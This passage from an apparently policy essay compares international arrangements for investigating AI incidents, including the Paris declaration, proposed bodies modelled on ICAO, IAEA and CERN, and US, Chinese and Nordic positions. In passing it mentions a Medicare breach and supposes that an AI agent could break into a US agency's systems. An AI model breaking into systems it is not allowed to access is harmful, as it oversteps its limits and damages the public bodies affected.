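The third commitment, on information sharing, reporting and early warning, comes closest to addressing investigations. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other warning signs of serious harm. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Governments do commit to offering whistleblowers secure, confidential channels.

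The Paris text's inclusion of warning signs is an advance because it covers near misses. But the text has no deadline, no contact point and no duty to tell the affected state. If an OpenAI employee had discovered the Medicare breach in August and followed this text, they would still have had to decide whom to tell and when.

| | Call for Control | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Yes: shared reports of serious safety incidents | Yes: alerts, a common classification and timely information |
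| Verification | Yes, as a task for a possible institution | Yes, but only as an area that urgently needs results |
| Investigation | No | No |

Verification means checking whether a company or state is keeping to agreed rules, while investigation means finding out why something went wrong, which may happen even when everyone keeps to the rules. In the hypothetical drug-dosing case, a verifier might confirm that the developer had run every required test on the update while patients in two countries were still getting too much of a drug. Both jobs need some of the same access. If a new institution could inspect logs to verify a safety rule, its founders could also let it share those logs with investigators, but they would have to write that into its mandate.

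### The criticism of the Paris text

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent non-profit in Paris, complained that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc notes that the text sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had campaigned for such limits before. When it launched a global call for "red lines", it argued that separate national efforts could not manage a technology without borders (CeSIA, 2025).

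Macron described the outcome more favourably, saying on the day of the meeting that everyone had made commitments on independent evaluation, sharing alerts after serious incidents, and developers' responsibility. He was not replying to CeSIA, whose complaint still applies because the declaration sets no penalty for a company that breaks these commitments.

CeSIA is right about the text's legal force, but the declaration has company signatures, which the Call lacks. The Dutch list has nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, so both sides of the July breach have signed. It also has nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Stanciuc counts six states and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Google and Meta are on neither list.

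A regulator or a customer can now ask OpenAI what it has done about alerts since November, which puts modest pressure on the company. A second, more specific agreement on logs, interviews and deadlines would help investigators more than stronger language in the first.

### Designs for a new institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of institution that governments might build. The paper does not propose a system for investigations, so the last column below is an inference from what each institution would do.

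| Model | Main task | Similar existing body | Possible use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Compare the causes found in many inquiries |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO and the IAEA | Write the rules on notice, evidence and lead states |
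| Frontier AI Collaborative | Widen access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Give poorer affected states tools and training |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct large-scale safety research | The physics laboratory CERN | Rerun a faulty model in a neutral laboratory |

The UN's scientific panel now does much of what Ho and colleagues wanted from the commission. The governance organisation is the closest match to the institution in the Call. The safety project is the most interesting for a disputed case, because it could be as neutral as the French laboratory that read Ethiopia's flight recorders. But Ho and colleagues warn that such a project might struggle to get access to the best models, and it would be no use to investigators without the relevant model. They also warn that it could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models.

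Robert Trager and colleagues offer a way to give international standards some force in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. It would work in roughly this order:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its companies.
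3. The organisation checks whether the state's system meets the standards, and certifies it if so.
4. Other states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and may refuse to sell them advanced chips.

Trager and colleagues drew on aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. In aviation, the US regulator stops a country's airlines from opening new routes to the United States if it finds that the country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. ICAO can't close American airspace itself, so its standards get much of their force from states that control access to their own airspace.

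Certification could solve a problem that Australia had after the Medicare breach. A state might lose its certificate unless its law required developers to preserve records after an incident and let the affected state's representative see them. But the threat works only if importing countries are willing to carry it out. The design is much more convincing if the United States takes part, because refusing products that rely on American AI would be extremely expensive for nearly everyone, and a US government that rejected the standards could reasonably doubt that others would enforce them.

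### What an "ICAO for AI" would do

ICAO rarely sends its own teams to investigate accidents, although people who ask for an "ICAO for AI" may picture an international team arriving at a developer's office after an incident. ICAO writes standards, and since 1999 it has audited how well states apply them. Accident investigation is one of the eight areas it audits. In the two 737 MAX inquiries, ICAO's contribution was the rules for conducting them.

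ICAO has made exceptions. It conducted fact-finding inquiries after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and after Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk in 2021. In both cases a government was accused of wrongdoing, and ICAO's council asked for the inquiry. A comparable AI body could reserve this power for incidents in which a state has a serious conflict of interest, but it would still need states to cooperate.

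An AI body modelled on ICAO would mostly set standards for investigations, as ICAO does in Annex 13, and audit whether members could carry them out. Auditors might check whether a country's contact point answers calls outside office hours, and whether a foreign representative could legally read a developer's logs. They could do this before any incident, when a government has less reason to hide problems.

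So countries would still need to build their own investigative capacity, even with a new institution. Few countries have specialists who can interpret an AI agent's records. If D and E had none, they would have to wait for someone else to read the evidence, even under the best possible standard. The new body should therefore help groups of small countries share an investigation team.

Speed would also be a difficulty. ICAO's Amendment 20 will apply more than two and a half years after its adoption, while developers release new models every few months. An AI annex should set out the duties that change slowly, such as notifying the affected state, and leave the list of records to a technical committee that can revise it each year.

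### The American and Chinese positions

According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), neither the United States nor China signed the Paris declaration or was on the Call's list in September. The UK, France and Japan were also missing from the Call's list then, but all three are on the Dutch list of Paris signatories.

The US government objects more to international control of AI than to working with other governments on it. In September 2025 its representative told the UN Security Council that the US rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel. Yet the US helped found the institutes' network, and its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions. The US might therefore be more likely to accept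 a narrow agreement on exchanging evidence than a new institution. Such an agreement would also serve American interests, since a foreign developer's AI agent could one day break into a US agency's systems.

China favours a larger role for the UN, but in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China has presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and widen access to AI, especially for developing countries. A state affected by an incident might use such a body to reach Chinese developers, but governments that distrust China would hesitate to send it details of unfixed weaknesses.

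The gap between the US and China may be growing, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) concludes from the summer's meetings. Aviation suggests that they could still cooperate on particular incidents. Both sit on ICAO's council, and their investigators worked together on the China Eastern crash. But China has not released a final report, which shows that technical cooperation doesn't guarantee an answer.

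### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. There is good historical evidence for this. States adopted the nuclear notification convention soon after Chernobyl and rewrote the international health rules within about two years of the 2003 SARS outbreak.

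The Chernobyl case also shows why preparation matters. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting cross-border radioactive releases in 1985, so negotiators in 1986 could start from an existing text. Without it, they would probably have taken longer or agreed to weaker terms.

A crisis doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Negotiations on a pandemic treaty began in December 2021, while covid was still killing thousands of people a day, but states did not adopt the text until May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. After an AI disaster, governments might also disagree about what it meant, blame each other's companies, and restrict access to the evidence investigators needed.

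The incidents of 2026 were serious enough to produce the Call and the Paris text but not a binding agreement. Governments could draft one now and test it in exercises. If a worse incident later made ministers willing to sign, they would at least know which clauses had failed in the exercises.

### A small group or every country

Because harm can occur anywhere, a body with limited membership may exclude the country with the most victims. A body that includes every country is also harder to dismiss as a club of rich states judging everyone else's failures. But negotiations among nearly 200 governments are slow, and a text they all accept may contain very little about evidence.

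A small group of countries could start coordinating investigations within months. The global standards against money laundering came from a task force of 16 members that the G7 created in 1989, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to them. The task force's members could pressure outsiders because banks everywhere wanted to do business with the members. However, many of the countries that later adopted the standards had no part in writing them, and some resented being left out.

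Enough governments are already willing to begin. At least eight of the ten founding members of the institutes' network have signed either the Call or the Paris declaration, so a group of signatories would have technical staff from the start. A single agreement among 30 countries would also replace the 435 agreements they would need if each pair negotiated separately.

Some countries are starting with one partner. Norway and the UK signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) three days after the Paris meeting. The UK's institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, will share practices in security, testing and evaluation. The statement creates no legal obligations and doesn't mention incidents, but the two countries could easily add a joint exercise. Norway could also work with a wider group. According to Nordic Defence Sector's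 *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), it will make the safety of the most capable models its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027. These eight governments already work together, so they would be a sensible group for a first trial.

The main objection is that a group without the United States can't compel most of the companies that matter. In the drug-dosing case, D and E could pool their medical evidence, but A's government could still forbid the developer to answer them. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris text, so they might also agree to preserve records and let investigators interview staff. Such an agreement would help when a company is willing and its government is indifferent, but it would fail in the hardest cases, such as when the government forbids the company to cooperate.

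Small groups could also become rival blocs, such as an American-aligned network and a body in Shanghai. Neither might then investigate an incident involving a Chinese model in a European hospital. To reduce this risk, the founding members should use the OECD's form, publish their procedures and let any affected country ask for help with a case. They should also promise to notify every affected state, including non-members, because warnings take little effort to send and patients shouldn't have to wait for one until their government joins.

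The OECD seems the best body to keep the contact list and the register for now, because it has the staff and could begin without a treaty. The institutes could supply the experts, and the lead state would run each investigation. Sensitive details should go directly between the governments concerned, so that countries wouldn't have to trust the OECD with them. The UN would be a better permanent choice if most countries eventually joined the arrangement.

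The UK's coming presidency of the G20 may provide an early chance to widen the group. Stanciuc reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during it. The G20 includes the United States, China and India. A procedure that several governments had already used on a real incident would be easier to present to them than another declaration.
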